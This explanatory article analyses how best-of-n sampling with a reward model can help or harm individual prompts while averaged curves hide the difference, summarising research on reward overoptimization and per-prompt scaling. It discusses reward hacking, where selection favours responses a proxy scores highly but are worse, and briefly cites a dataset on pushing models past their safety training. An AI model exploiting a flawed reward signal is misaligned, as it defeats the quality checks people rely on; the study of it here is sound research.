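# How averaged best-of-n gains hide differences between prompts

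## What a best-of-n curve measures and what it averages over

Best-of-n sampling improves a language model's output without retraining it. The operator gives the model a prompt, draws n separate responses, scores each with a second model, called a reward model, and keeps the one with the highest score. The reward model is usually a language model that developers have fine-tuned on pairs of responses, with the better one in each pair marked, to give a single number for any prompt and response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the field from a statistical perspective, describes the reward model's use here "as a reranker rather than as a training objective". Researchers also call the method rejection sampling and use it for mathematics, chat and image generation, often as a baseline for more elaborate methods.

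Experimenters usually run best-of-n on a hundred or more prompts and publish one curve of average quality against n. If the curve rises, selection helps on average, but you can't tell from the curve alone whether it helps on most prompts or on any given one.

### One prompt and four responses

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) includes the responses that best-of-n picked for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A fairly weak model with 1.2 billion parameters wrote the responses, and each has two scores. Here are four of the responses.

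| Response (shortened) | Reward-model score | True quality ("gold" score) |
|---|---|---|
| A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| A tornado, with a description of the winds | 0.90 | −0.34 |

Suppose a draw of four turned up exactly these. Best-of-4 looks only at the middle column, so it returns the tornado. Had the draw stopped at the first three, best-of-3 would have returned the sponge, which is the answer to the riddle. (The scores are real, but the draw is an illustration: each of these responses was the winner at a different n, from 1 to 100.)

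The right-hand column shows the score the experimenter cares about. In a mathematics test it would be 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. In a chat setting it might be a human rating. Human ratings are expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a large reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on the gold model's labels and used them to select responses. The gold model's scores are "true" only in a loose sense. When they selected from 30,000 responses to the riddle, they got a sentence about potholes, which the gold model scored 0.55, higher than the sponge answer. Gao and colleagues list the gap between such labels and what people want as the main limitation of their design.

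### Baseline, per-prompt effect and average effect

The result of a single draw depends partly on luck, so the definitions use expected values, meaning the average result if the same draw were repeated endlessly for the same prompt.

Qₙ(x) is the expected true quality of the best-of-n response to prompt x. With n = 1 there is nothing to select from, so Q₁(x) is the expected quality of one ordinary response, called the prompt's *baseline*. For right-or-wrong tasks, the baseline equals the success rate p, the share of responses that are correct. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) write the same kind of quantity as J(π; x), the expected true reward of a response policy π at prompt x.

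The *per-prompt effect* is the difference that selection makes to that prompt:

Δₙ(x) = Qₙ(x) − Q₁(x)

The *average effect* is the mean of these differences over a stated set of m prompts:

average effect = (1/m) × [Δₙ(x₁) + Δₙ(x₂) + … + Δₙ(xₘ)]

The riddle can show what a per-prompt effect looks like. If a model gave each of the four responses above a quarter of the time, its baseline would be the plain mean of their gold scores, −0.10. If the responses are ranked by reward-model score from 1 (mussels) to 4 (tornado), the probability that best-of-n selects the response with rank k is (k/4)ⁿ − ((k−1)/4)ⁿ. At n = 2, it selects the tornado response 44% of the time and the sponge response 31%. Weighting the gold scores by these probabilities gives an effect of +0.07 at n = 2, −0.01 at n = 4 and −0.16 at n = 8. As n grows, best-of-n selects the tornado response nearly always, and the effect approaches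 −0.24. This prompt's own curve peaks at n = 2, and at n = 8 it is a *harmed prompt*, meaning that its true effect there is negative.

A published best-of-n curve is the mean of many curves, one for each prompt. Subtracting each prompt's baseline before averaging gives the same result as averaging first and then subtracting the average baseline, because the mean of the differences equals the difference of the means. So a plot of raw accuracy against n also shows the average gain, which is the curve's height at n minus its height at n = 1.

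A best-of-n curve averages over repeated draws, which removes unwanted variation due to luck. It also averages over prompts, which hides differences between them that a user of the method may need to know about.

### A hundred prompts with an average effect of +0.06

On a hypothetical test of 100 prompts graded right or wrong, best-of-n selection at some fixed n raises the success rate by 0.5 on 20 prompts, leaves it unchanged on 60, and lowers it by 0.2 on the other 20. The baselines below are one set consistent with these changes.

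| Number of prompts | Baseline | With best-of-n | Per-prompt effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4 | 0.9 | +0.5 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Mean of all 100 | 0.54 | 0.60 | +0.06 |

The gains total 20 × 0.5 = 10 and the losses total 20 × 0.2 = 4, so the average effect over 100 prompts is (10 − 4) / 100 = +0.06. A paper would correctly report that best-of-n raised accuracy from 54% to 60%, but the median effect is 0 and no prompt has an effect of 0.06.

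A 6-point rise in average accuracy over 100 prompts can come from very different changes. Accuracy could rise by 0.06 on every prompt. Six prompts could go from never right to always right while the other 94 stay the same. Or 53 could go from always wrong to always right while the other 47 do the opposite, which would be alarming to deploy.

### The curve that rises and then falls

Most later work refers back to the averaged curve from Gao and colleagues. They took prompts from a broad range of written instructions, selected responses with proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and plotted the mean gold score as selection became stronger. The mean gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. This fall is called overoptimization, or reward hacking.

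They fitted the best-of-n curve with a short formula:

R(d) = d(α − βd), where d = √KL and KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far selection has moved the returned responses from what the model ordinarily produces. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The formula is a parabola in d that peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues settled on it using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000. It fit well, which is strong support for an empirical law.

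The law describes a mean over prompts, though. KL in this formula depends only on n, so at a given n every prompt has the same horizontal position, regardless of how selection affects it. Gao and colleagues also shifted the gold scores so that the unselected model averages 0, but individual prompts may start well above or below that.

The riddle, in an appendix, is the only per-prompt result in the paper. The selected response had a gold score of −0.52 at n = 1 and 0.48 at n = 10. The score then dropped to −0.34 from n = 100 to n = 1,000, and recovered to 0.27 at n = 3,000 and 0.55 at n = 30,000. The caption notes that individual questions do not follow as clean a trend as the average, and this riddle clearly does not. But the table gives only one selected response at each n, which is not the same as Qₙ(x). Some of the variation must be due to chance in which responses were sampled, and we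 can't tell how much from one riddle.

### Two averaged results from 2026

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, took up the same design with larger models. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters and their proxies 0.6 to 4 billion. They wanted to know how the gain depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and they varied M from 600 to 300,000. Their answer is that the achievable gain grows roughly as

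√min{log M, K}

where K is the budget for the KL divergence above. More selection pays until K reaches about log M. Past that point the training data are the bottleneck, and pushing harder on the proxy risks overoptimization.

For the smallest proxy, trained on noiseless labels, √log M explains 99.2% of the variance in the peak gain and log M explains 99.0%, which is too small a difference to tell which fits better. In the tests on the larger proxies, √log M fits better than log M. Growth in proportion to M or √M fits much worse throughout.

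They drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 evaluation prompts, over a million in all, and tried values of n up to 8,192. For each prompt, they measured the gain over that prompt's own mean at n = 1 and divided it by a fixed standard deviation. They then averaged the results over the 128 prompts, so they had an estimate of the effect on each prompt at every n before they computed the published mean. The main results use the peak of the mean curve, which sets a single n for all 128 prompts.

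Their appendices plot more mean curves and include histograms of gold scores for four individual prompts, including one about a scrolling script and one about a railway recruitment exam. These histograms show how the scores spread *before* any selection. All four are skewed towards a tail of low scores, but to different degrees, with the creative-writing prompt skewed the most. The appendices don't show the effect of selection on any single prompt.

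A different mix of prompts could also give a different average effect with the same models and the same n. Of the 128 prompts in the set, 43 are labelled as coding, 14 as mathematics and 8 as creative writing (labels may overlap), while 67 have no topic label. Every prompt counts equally in the mean, so coding prompts make up about a third of the weight.

The other case uses right-or-wrong answers. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested best-of-n on GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level arithmetic word problems, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a small open reward model. Each point on their curves is the share of problems for which the selected response had the correct answer, averaged over three resampled runs. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512.

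The proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the score of any response that looks unlike the model's usual output. With this penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and ended at 81.1%. On BigBench-Hard, a set of harder reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7% when the reward model alone selected responses, and from 18.5% to 11.0% with the penalty.

Average accuracies at two values of n limit how many problems can have switched between right and wrong, and the limits are narrower when accuracy is near 0% or 100% than when it is in the middle. On GSM8K, accuracy drops by 7.8 problems per 100 from the peak to n = 512, which is the number of problems lost minus the number gained. Only the 20.7 problems per 100 that were wrong at the peak could be gained, so between 0 and 20.7 went from wrong to right, and between 7.8 and 28.5 went from right to wrong. The reward model may have turned a few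 right answers wrong and left the rest alone, or it may have changed the result on about half the set. The range is narrower for BigBench-Hard. Only 1.7 problems per 100 are right at the end, so selection lost between 15.6 and 17.3.

The paper uses individual problems as illustrations. In one, about loads of laundry, the response that the reward model ranked first of 1,000 is wrong. In another, about rodents in a pet shop, a correct response ranked 976th. An appendix adds scatter plots of the scores for two more problems. Best-of-1,000 would fail on the laundry pool, but the paper doesn't report what share of those 1,000 responses were right, so readers can't calculate the effect of selection on that prompt. Yu and colleagues do not count how many problems selection helped or harmed anywhere in the main text or appendices.

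Some papers report one number for each reward model instead of a full curve. Huang and colleagues used a different small model with n = 8,192 and report that selection changed its GSM8K accuracy by −5.6% with one reward model and by +13.1% with another. So even the sign of an average effect depends on the combination of model, reward model, prompts and n, and a claim about "best-of-n on GSM8K" needs to specify all four.

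### What the average leaves open

The averaged curve alone does not show how many prompts benefit, how many are harmed, or whether anyone could tell the two groups apart before selecting.

The counts matter because gains and losses usually affect different people. In the 100-prompt example, a user whose questions all resemble the last 20 gets worse answers, even though the method's average effect is positive. The number of harmed prompts can't be calculated from the number that benefit, because some prompts may not change.

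The counts would be useful if the operator could tell the harmed prompts from the rest beforehand. In the example, recognising the 20 harmed prompts and returning an ordinary response to each would raise the average effect from +0.06 to +0.10. Huang and colleagues warn that a closely related task, knowing the n at which overoptimization sets in, may be impossible, "especially on a per-prompt basis". Their theory gives a reason to expect this n to vary between prompts, because the bound they prove for best-of-n holds for one prompt at a time and contains the reward model's error on that prompt.

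Visible features of a prompt may still help predict how it responds to a larger n. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) applies best-of-n to image generation, with a vision-language model picking the image. The mean curve over all 398 prompts is still rising at n = 32. For what the paper calls new-object prompts, the mean peaks at n = 20 and is 0.6 points lower at n = 32. An operator could identify these prompts before generating any images. However, the drop is small enough to be noise, and the new-object curve is also an average, over fewer prompts.

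## Why selection helps, does nothing or does harm on a single prompt

Selection can help, do nothing or do harm even in the simplest case, best-of-2 on a prompt with right-or-wrong answers. The effect depends only on the prompt's success rate p and the *ranking accuracy* a, the probability that the reward model scores a random correct response to this prompt above a random incorrect one. Scores unrelated to correctness would give a = 0.5.

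### Two responses

With probability p², both responses are correct, and best-of-2 returns a correct one whatever the scores are. With probability (1 − p)², both are wrong, and no scoring can rescue the draw. The scores matter only when one response is correct and the other is not. This happens with probability 2p(1 − p), and best-of-2 then returns the correct one with probability a. Adding up the ways to succeed gives

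Q₂ = p² + 2p(1 − p)a

and subtracting the baseline p leaves the per-prompt effect:

Δ₂ = p(1 − p)(2a − 1)

| Success rate p | Ranking accuracy a | p(1 − p) | 2a − 1 | Effect of best-of-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.25 | +0.6 | +0.15 |
| 0.98 | 0.8 | 0.0196 | +0.6 | +0.012 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.25 | −0.4 | −0.10 |

The factor p(1 − p) reflects how often the draw contains both a success and a failure, and 2a − 1 reflects how accurately the reward model chooses between them. The reward model is equally accurate in the first two rows, but selection adds 15 points to the success rate in one and about 1 point in the other.

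An effect near zero therefore has two possible causes. If p is close to 0 or 1, the two responses are nearly always both correct or both wrong, so choosing between them rarely changes the result. If a is close to one half, the scores carry almost no information about correctness, so the choice is close to random. A better reward model would help in the second case but could do almost nothing in the first.

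At n = 2, selection does harm only when a is below one half, meaning the reward model scores wrong responses above right ones more often than not. Because p(1 − p) never exceeds 0.25, best-of-2 can't raise or lower any prompt's success rate by more than 25 percentage points.

The formula gives the same result for p = 0.98 and p = 0.02, but this symmetry holds only at n = 2. With more responses, selection can still add at most 2 percentage points at p = 0.98, while at p = 0.02, selecting from 100 responses with a perfect reward model would raise the success rate to 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%.

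### Any number of responses

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves an identity that extends the formula to any n. The paper uses it to predict when selection makes a model more likely to endorse a user's false belief, but the identity holds for any bounded property of a response, including true quality.

The identity uses the *reward quantile* U of a response, which is the share of the model's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. The top-scoring response has U = 1 and the median response has U = 0.5. The effect of best-of-n is then

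Δₙ = n × Cov(true quality, Uⁿ⁻¹)

where the covariance runs over ordinary, unselected responses to this one prompt. It is positive when responses of above-average quality also tend to have above-average values of Uⁿ⁻¹.

The derivation is short. A response at quantile u wins if the other n − 1 responses all score lower, which has probability uⁿ⁻¹, and it could be any of the n draws. So best-of-n returns it n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as often as ordinary sampling would. These weights average 1. Qₙ is the average of quality times weight, the baseline is average quality times average weight, and the difference between the two is a covariance by definition. The identity is exact as long as different draws never tie in score. (The riddle example in the previous section needed a separate formula because a model with only four possible responses often draws the same one twice.)

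For right-or-wrong responses, the identity becomes

Δₙ = n × p(1 − p) × [average of Uⁿ⁻¹ over correct responses − average of Uⁿ⁻¹ over incorrect ones]

At n = 2 the bracket equals a − ½, which gives back the earlier formula.

When n is large, the result of best-of-n depends almost entirely on how good the top-scoring few percent of responses are, because they get nearly all the weight. At n = 2 the weight is 2u, which is 2 for the best-scoring response, 1 for the median and 0 for the worst. At n = 100 a response at the very top has a weight of 100, while one at the 90th percentile has a weight of about 0.003. The top-scoring 5% of responses supply 10% of the winners at n = 2, 40% at n = 10 and 99.4% at n = 100.

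Ranking accuracy averages over all pairs of responses, so it determines the effect of selection at n = 2 but is a poor predictor of the effect at n = 100. In a hypothetical example, half the responses to a prompt are correct. Ordered from lowest to highest score, the first 45% are wrong, the next 50% are correct, and the top 5% are wrong, perhaps because they share a mistake that looks impressive. Each correct response outscores 90% of the wrong ones, so a = 0.9. The success rate of best-of-n on this prompt is 0.95ⁿ − 0.45ⁿ.

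| n | Success rate | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.70 | +0.20 |
| 4 | 0.77 | +0.27 |
| 14 | 0.49 | −0.01 |
| 100 | 0.006 | −0.49 |

So the rule that selection does harm only when a is below one half holds only for n = 2. With more responses, selection can do serious harm on a prompt even when the reward model gets 90% of the comparisons right.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, built a similar case from real reward-model scores. They generated 60,000 responses to one summarisation prompt and set true quality equal to the reward model's score, except among the highest-scoring responses, where they made quality fall as the score rose. True quality under best-of-n eventually declined as n grew. Even when only the top 5% of responses were altered this way, a softer selection rule that sometimes returns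 a lower-scoring response beat best-of-n by about 10% from roughly n = 50. Because they added the reward model's errors by hand, the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how common it is.

### A perfect ranking cannot do harm

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model which ranks all responses to a prompt correctly is optimal for best-of-n on that prompt. In any draw of n responses, such a model gives the best response the highest score, so no other reward model could select a better one from the same draw. Since this holds for every draw, no other reward model does better on average.

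With a perfect ranking, selection can't do harm, because the best of n responses is at least as good as the first one drawn. For right-or-wrong tasks, the success rate then equals *coverage*, the probability that at least one of the n responses is correct, which is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Any shortfall from coverage and any harm come from ranking errors, but ranking errors don't always cause harm. In the first row of the first table, the reward model gets one in five mixed pairs wrong, and selection still adds 15 points.

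Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores. In reinforcement learning, where the scores train the language model, their spacing matters too. Razin and colleagues took a perfect reward model and squeezed its scores closer together without changing their order, so best-of-n would have returned the same responses. But a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on the squeezed scores improved more slowly than it did with several less accurate reward models.

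### The best right response against the best wrong one

Real reward models make ranking errors, and at large n the errors near the top of the ranking matter most. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) describe best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct response and the highest-scoring incorrect one. Best-of-n succeeds exactly when the correct one scores higher. If each response is correct with probability p, a draw of n responses contains about np correct ones and n(1 − p) incorrect ones. As n grows, the top score in each group climbs into the upper tail of its distribution, and extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, describes how fast each one climbs.

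Their analysis yields four phases. The success rate rises from n = 1 to n = 2 if a is above one half and falls if a is below it. As n grows, the success rate tends to 1 if the correct responses have the stronger upper tail, and to 0 if the incorrect responses do.

| Phase | From n = 1 to 2 | As n grows without limit | Typical curve | Condition if scores are Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iA | up | tends to 1 | steady improvement | correct mean higher, correct spread larger or equal |
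| iB | down | tends to 1 | falls, then recovers | correct mean lower, correct spread larger |
| iiA | up | tends to 0 | rises, then falls | correct mean higher, incorrect spread larger |
| iiB | down | tends to 0 | steady decline | correct mean lower, incorrect spread larger or equal |

The last column applies when the scores of correct and incorrect responses each follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The highest of m draws from a Gaussian lies near

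mean + spread × √(2 log m)

where "spread" is the standard deviation. The mean contributes a fixed amount, while the spread contributes an amount that keeps growing with m. At small n the group with the higher mean tends to win, and at large enough n the group with the larger spread does. The combination that produces a rise followed by a fall is therefore a higher mean for correct responses and a larger spread for incorrect ones. This could describe a reward model that is usually right but erratic about wrong answers, giving most of them low scores and a few very high ones.

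In the borderline phase, neither tail dominates and the success rate settles somewhere between 0 and 1 as n grows. With Gaussian scores, this happens only when the two distributions are identical. The scores then carry no information, so best-of-n has no effect at any n.

The limits of 0 and 1 imply that even a prompt with a 99% success rate approaches certain failure as n grows if its few wrong responses have the stronger tail. But the theory sets no upper limit on how many responses that would take. Progress can also be slow in the improving phases. Under a perfect ranking, the failure rate on a prompt shrinks exponentially with n. Yano and colleagues show that with Gaussian scores and an imperfect reward model, it shrinks only roughly as a power of n, so each further gain requires many more responses.

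### Where the curve turns

In the rise-then-fall phase, the two maxima cross at some n. Setting the two approximate maxima equal, with n in place of both group sizes, gives the crossover

n* = exp( (mean gap)² / (2 × (spread gap)²) )

The mean gap is the correct mean minus the incorrect mean, and the spread gap is the incorrect spread minus the correct spread. Suppose the correct scores have a spread of 1 and the incorrect scores a spread of 1.5.

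| Mean gap | Crossover n* |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 7 |
| 1.5 | about 90 |
| 2 | about 3,000 |

Doubling the mean gap raises n* to the fourth power. Two prompts with similar score statistics can therefore have very different values of n*, and a small error in the estimated gaps causes a large error in n*.

The crossover n* is a leading-order estimate that keeps only the largest terms and omits p, so it approximates the best n. For the first row of the table with p = 0.5, integrating numerically over the two distributions puts the best n near 5, with a success rate of about 0.65. The success rate doesn't drop below the baseline of 0.5 until around n = 70. So n* roughly marks where the success rate starts to fall, but selection may still beat the baseline well beyond it.

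Yano and colleagues simulated Gaussian scores with success rates from 0.05 to 0.5. All four curve shapes appeared as predicted, and n* was close to the peak. This confirms the mathematics, but real scores may not be Gaussian.

### The same four shapes without Gaussian scores

Khalaf and colleagues found the same set of shapes a year earlier with a different method. Their four scenarios are monotonic improvement, reward hacking (a rise, then a fall), "reward grokking" (a fall, then a rise) and immediate decline, which correspond to phases iA, iiA, iB and iiB. They plot true quality against the reward quantile and use the slope at each end to identify the scenario. If quality rises with score at the bottom of the range and falls with score at the top, the scenario is reward hacking. Because this method doesn't require dividing responses into right and wrong, it also covers human ratings and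 other graded measures.

The slope at the bottom is of limited use because it describes the curve as n shrinks towards zero, and n can't be less than one. A prompt can have a few oddly scored responses at the very bottom and still gain from best-of-2. For right-or-wrong tasks, best-of-2 improves on a single response exactly when a exceeds one half.

The curve of true quality against n can turn more than once, although Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that it has at most one turning point for any bounded measure of quality. If a response is correct only when its reward quantile is between 0.5 and 0.9 or above 0.9999, the success rate is 0.40 at n = 1, 0.60 at n = 3, 0.01 at n = 50 and 0.63 at n = 10,000, so the curve turns twice. The proof applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with n. The claim does hold when quality rises and then falls once as the score increases,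 which may well be the usual pattern. But an experimenter who sees a prompt's curve fall can't be certain that it won't rise again at larger n.

HedgeTune, a method for finding the best n, relies on there being a single turning point. It also needs true-quality scores for a calibration set of responses, for example from a stronger and more expensive reward model.

### How often real prompts meet the conditions

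Yano and colleagues tested their account on a public dataset of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model answering it. The problems come from two mathematics benchmarks (GSM8K and the harder MATH), a set of formal proofs and a set of programming contests. Each pair has 10,000 responses labelled correct or incorrect. The researchers scored the responses with six open reward models that rank high on a reward-model leaderboard. To estimate the success rate at a given n, they drew n of the 10,000 responses 1,000 times and averaged the results.

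Their summary of the scores covers three combinations of benchmark and language model, each with the six reward models. Correct responses have the higher mean score in all 18 cases. Incorrect responses have the larger variance in 16, and both exceptions involve the same 4-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork series. This pattern should produce a rise followed by a fall.

An appendix reports how often problem instances meet the conditions. The correct mean is higher in 88.9% of instances and lower in 11.1%. The following shares further divide these instances by which group has the larger spread, and two of them are calculated by subtraction.

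| Phase predicted by the Gaussian conditions | Share of problem instances |
|---|---|
| Steady improvement (iA) | 18.1% |
| Falls, then recovers (iB) | 1.4% |
| Rises, then falls (iiA) | 70.8% |
| Steady decline (iiB) | 9.7% |

If the Gaussian description is roughly right, best-of-2 lowers the success rate on about one instance in nine, and on most of the rest selection starts to do harm beyond some n.

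But average accuracy over the whole dataset did not fall. For each of the four reward models with published accuracy tables, it rose between n = 32 and n = 8,192, for instance from 33.5% to 39.5% with the largest Skywork–Qwen model. Both findings can hold because the conditions predict where a curve ends up, not how soon it turns. Putting the published means and variances into the formula for n* gives roughly 20 for one reward model (RAMO) on GSM8K. For the largest Skywork–Qwen model on MATH problems answered by Pythia-12B, an older open language model, the two spreads are almost equal, and n* is larger than any number of samples one could draw. These figures summarise many problems at once, so they only illustrate the range. Still, if a prompt meets the condition but its n* is that large, its accuracy improves in practice.

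The Gaussian assumption is also doubtful. Yano and colleagues ran a standard goodness-of-fit test on the scores of Pythia-12B's responses to MATH problems. For incorrect responses, a Gaussian passed on 45% of problems with one 8-billion-parameter Skywork model and on only 9% with the other. A skewed Gaussian passed on 67% and 41%. Whatever the shape of the distributions, selection succeeds when the highest-scoring correct response outscores the highest-scoring incorrect one. But the formula for n* assumes Gaussians and uses their means and spreads to extrapolate into the tail, where a poor fit matters most. The 71% is best read as the share of problems with the warning sign, and the share that selection harms at any realistic n is probably much smaller.

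### Stopping before the fall

An operator who knew n* for each prompt could stop drawing responses there. The difficulty is that n* depends on the scores of correct and incorrect responses, and at the time of use nobody knows which are which. Yano and colleagues propose a rule that guesses:

1. Draw at least 32 responses and score them.
2. Fit a mixture of two Gaussians to the scores, and treat the one with the higher mean as the correct responses and the other as the incorrect ones.
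3. If the lower group has the larger spread, compute n* from the fitted values.
4. Stop if the number of responses drawn so far has reached n*. Otherwise continue, up to the planned n.
5. Return the highest-scoring response drawn.

The minimum of 32 is there because the Gaussian approximation for the maximum is unreliable in small samples. At n = 32 it is still off by 3–4% on average.

The researchers report results separately for the problems on which reward hacking occurs. The table gives accuracy on those problems.

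| Reward model | n = 32 | n = 8,192 | n = 8,192 with the stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork–Qwen, 1.7 billion parameters | 15.8% | 3.7% | 7.9% |
| Skywork–Qwen, 4 billion | 25.2% | 17.9% | 20.0% |
| Skywork–Qwen, 8 billion | 15.7% | 4.9% | 8.6% |
| Allen AI Llama, 8 billion | 19.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% |

The rule roughly doubles accuracy for three of the four reward models at the largest n, but in every row accuracy is still well below that of plain best-of-32. The rule evidently stops too late on many of these problems or never stops. The size of the collapse is also somewhat uncertain. When n is 8,192 and the pool holds 10,000 responses, the winner is nearly always one of the few highest-scoring responses in the pool, so the result for each problem depends on those few.

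Stopping at 32 responses on every problem would lose the gains on problems where more responses help. Over the whole dataset, the rule leaves accuracy at n = 8,192 almost unchanged for the three Skywork models and raises it by 0.7 points for the Allen AI model. Its clearest benefit is that it saves between 21% and 32% of the computation at that n. With equal computation, it was also more accurate than five variants of an earlier stopping rule at budgets of 128 responses or more. At a budget of 1,024, its accuracy was 33.9%, while the best variant reached 32.2%.

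The guess in step 2 fails when wrong responses have the higher mean score. On a prompt in steady decline, the higher group is the wrong one and also has the larger spread, so the rule never stops early and the operator gets ordinary best-of-n, even though selection harms these prompts from the second response onwards. On a prompt that falls and then recovers, the rule stops early and can cut off the recovery. Yano and colleagues note that only 1.4% of instances are of this kind. They suggest acting only when the two fitted means differ by at least 1.0. By their count of the true score means, this would reduce the share of instances at risk to 0.4%, but also cut the share that could benefit from 71% to 57%.

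Even when correct responses have the higher mean score, the two fitted groups may not correspond to right and wrong responses. Fitting a mixture of two Gaussians produces two groups from almost any set of scores. If nearly all responses to a prompt are wrong, the groups may separate long answers from short ones, or complete answers from truncated ones. Yano and colleagues list scores without two distinct peaks, and scores far from Gaussian, among the cases that need more work.

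## How different prompts combine into one average curve

An average curve can have a shape that no individual prompt's curve has, even when there are only two kinds of prompt. In a hypothetical test, each response to 60% of the prompts is correct with probability 0.3, and the reward model always scores correct responses above incorrect ones. Best-of-n succeeds on these prompts if at least one of the n responses is correct, which has probability 1 − 0.7ⁿ. On the other 40%, each response is correct with probability 0.9, but the reward model always scores incorrect responses above correct ones. Best-of-n then succeeds only if all n responses are correct, which has probability 0.9ⁿ.

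| n | First group (60% of prompts) | Second group (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.74 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

Every extra response raises the success rate in the first group and lowers it in the second. The test contains no prompt for which some selection helps and too much hurts, although the last column on its own looks like overoptimization setting in near n = 8.

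The average rises and then falls because the first group's gains shrink faster than the second group's losses. Going from n to n + 1 responses adds 0.18 × 0.7ⁿ to the average through the first group and subtracts 0.04 × 0.9ⁿ through the second. At n = 1, the gain is 0.126 and the loss is 0.036. Each further response shrinks the gain by 30% and the loss by only 10%, so the loss is larger from n = 6 onwards.

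An operator who misreads this curve and stops at n = 6 on every prompt gets a success rate of 0.74. One who could tell the groups apart would draw 64 responses for the first group and one for the second, and get 0.96. But a peak in an average may also reflect real overoptimization, since some individual prompts have curves that rise and then fall, as the previous section showed.

### Exponential on each problem, a power law on average

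The clearest case in real data concerns coverage, the probability that at least one of n responses is correct. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024) sampled up to 10,000 answers to each of a set of mathematics problems and found that the negative logarithm of average coverage falls as a power law in n. When coverage is close to 1, this quantity nearly equals the average failure rate, so each tenfold increase in n divides the failure rate by about the same factor.

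Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, pointed out that it is odd for the average failure rate to follow a power law. On a single problem with success rate p, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls exponentially, much faster than a power law, because each attempt removes the same fraction of the remaining failure probability. They plotted the curves separately for 128 problems from the MATH benchmark, answered by Pythia models. Every problem's curve was exponential, but the average was a power law. The exponential curves are almost a mathematical necessity, since the attempts are independent draws, but the power law in the average needed explaining.

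The explanation lies in how success rates vary between problems. A convenient way to describe them is the Beta distribution, a family of distributions between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The first parameter sets how many problems have success rates close to zero: near zero, the density is proportional to p^(α−1), so a smaller α means more nearly hopeless problems. Averaging (1 − p)ⁿ over Beta(1, 1), which spreads success rates evenly from 0 to 1, gives

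average failure rate = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1)

*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives an exact formula for other values of α and β, which approaches a constant times n^(−α) for large n. The table compares three hypothetical benchmarks, all with an average success rate of 0.5.

| n | Failure rate if every problem has p = 0.5 | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(½, ½) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
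| 10 | 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.176 |
| 100 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 0.010 | 0.056 |
| 1,000 | effectively 0 | 0.001 | 0.018 |

In the last two columns, the average improves more slowly as n grows because the easier problems soon stop contributing failures, not because any problem gets harder. At n = 100 with Beta(1, 1), the 5% of problems with success rates below 0.05 account for 99.4% of the remaining failures. The failure rate on each of these problems also falls exponentially, but very slowly. Halving the average failure rate takes 2^(1/α) times as many attempts, so about twice as many with Beta(1, 1) and four times as many with Beta(½, ½).

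Schaeffer and colleagues prove a more general result that doesn't depend on the Beta family. For large n, the average follows a power law with exponent b if the density of success rates p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), and under mild regularity conditions the converse also holds. A second dataset, on getting models past their safety training, contains an exception that supports the explanation. One model's average improved faster than any power law, and for that model every prompt succeeded within the sampling budget, leaving no tail of prompts that almost never succeed.

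The exponent of an average coverage curve measures how densely the success rates of individual problems cluster near zero, but it doesn't describe the rest of the distribution. Schaeffer and colleagues found it more efficient to fit a distribution to the problems' success rates and calculate the average curve from that. On synthetic data with a known exponent, the relative error was about a tenth of what they got by fitting a line to the average curve. The method still needs an assumption about the shape of the tail, because a sample of 1,000 attempts can't distinguish a success rate of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million.

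A common shortcut for estimating coverage is to put a benchmark's average success rate, p, into 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Bay and Yearick prove that this overstates coverage whenever problems differ in difficulty and n is at least 2. They analysed a public set of responses by a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. The model's average success rate was about 0.27, which gives an estimated coverage of 0.96 at n = 10 and practically 1 at n = 256. Measured coverage at n = 256 was 0.88.

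### Voting gets better on easy questions and worse on hard ones

Coverage can't fall as n grows, so averaging can only change how quickly it rises. Majority voting draws n answers and returns the most common one, without a reward model. With this method, the curves for individual prompts can fall as well as rise.

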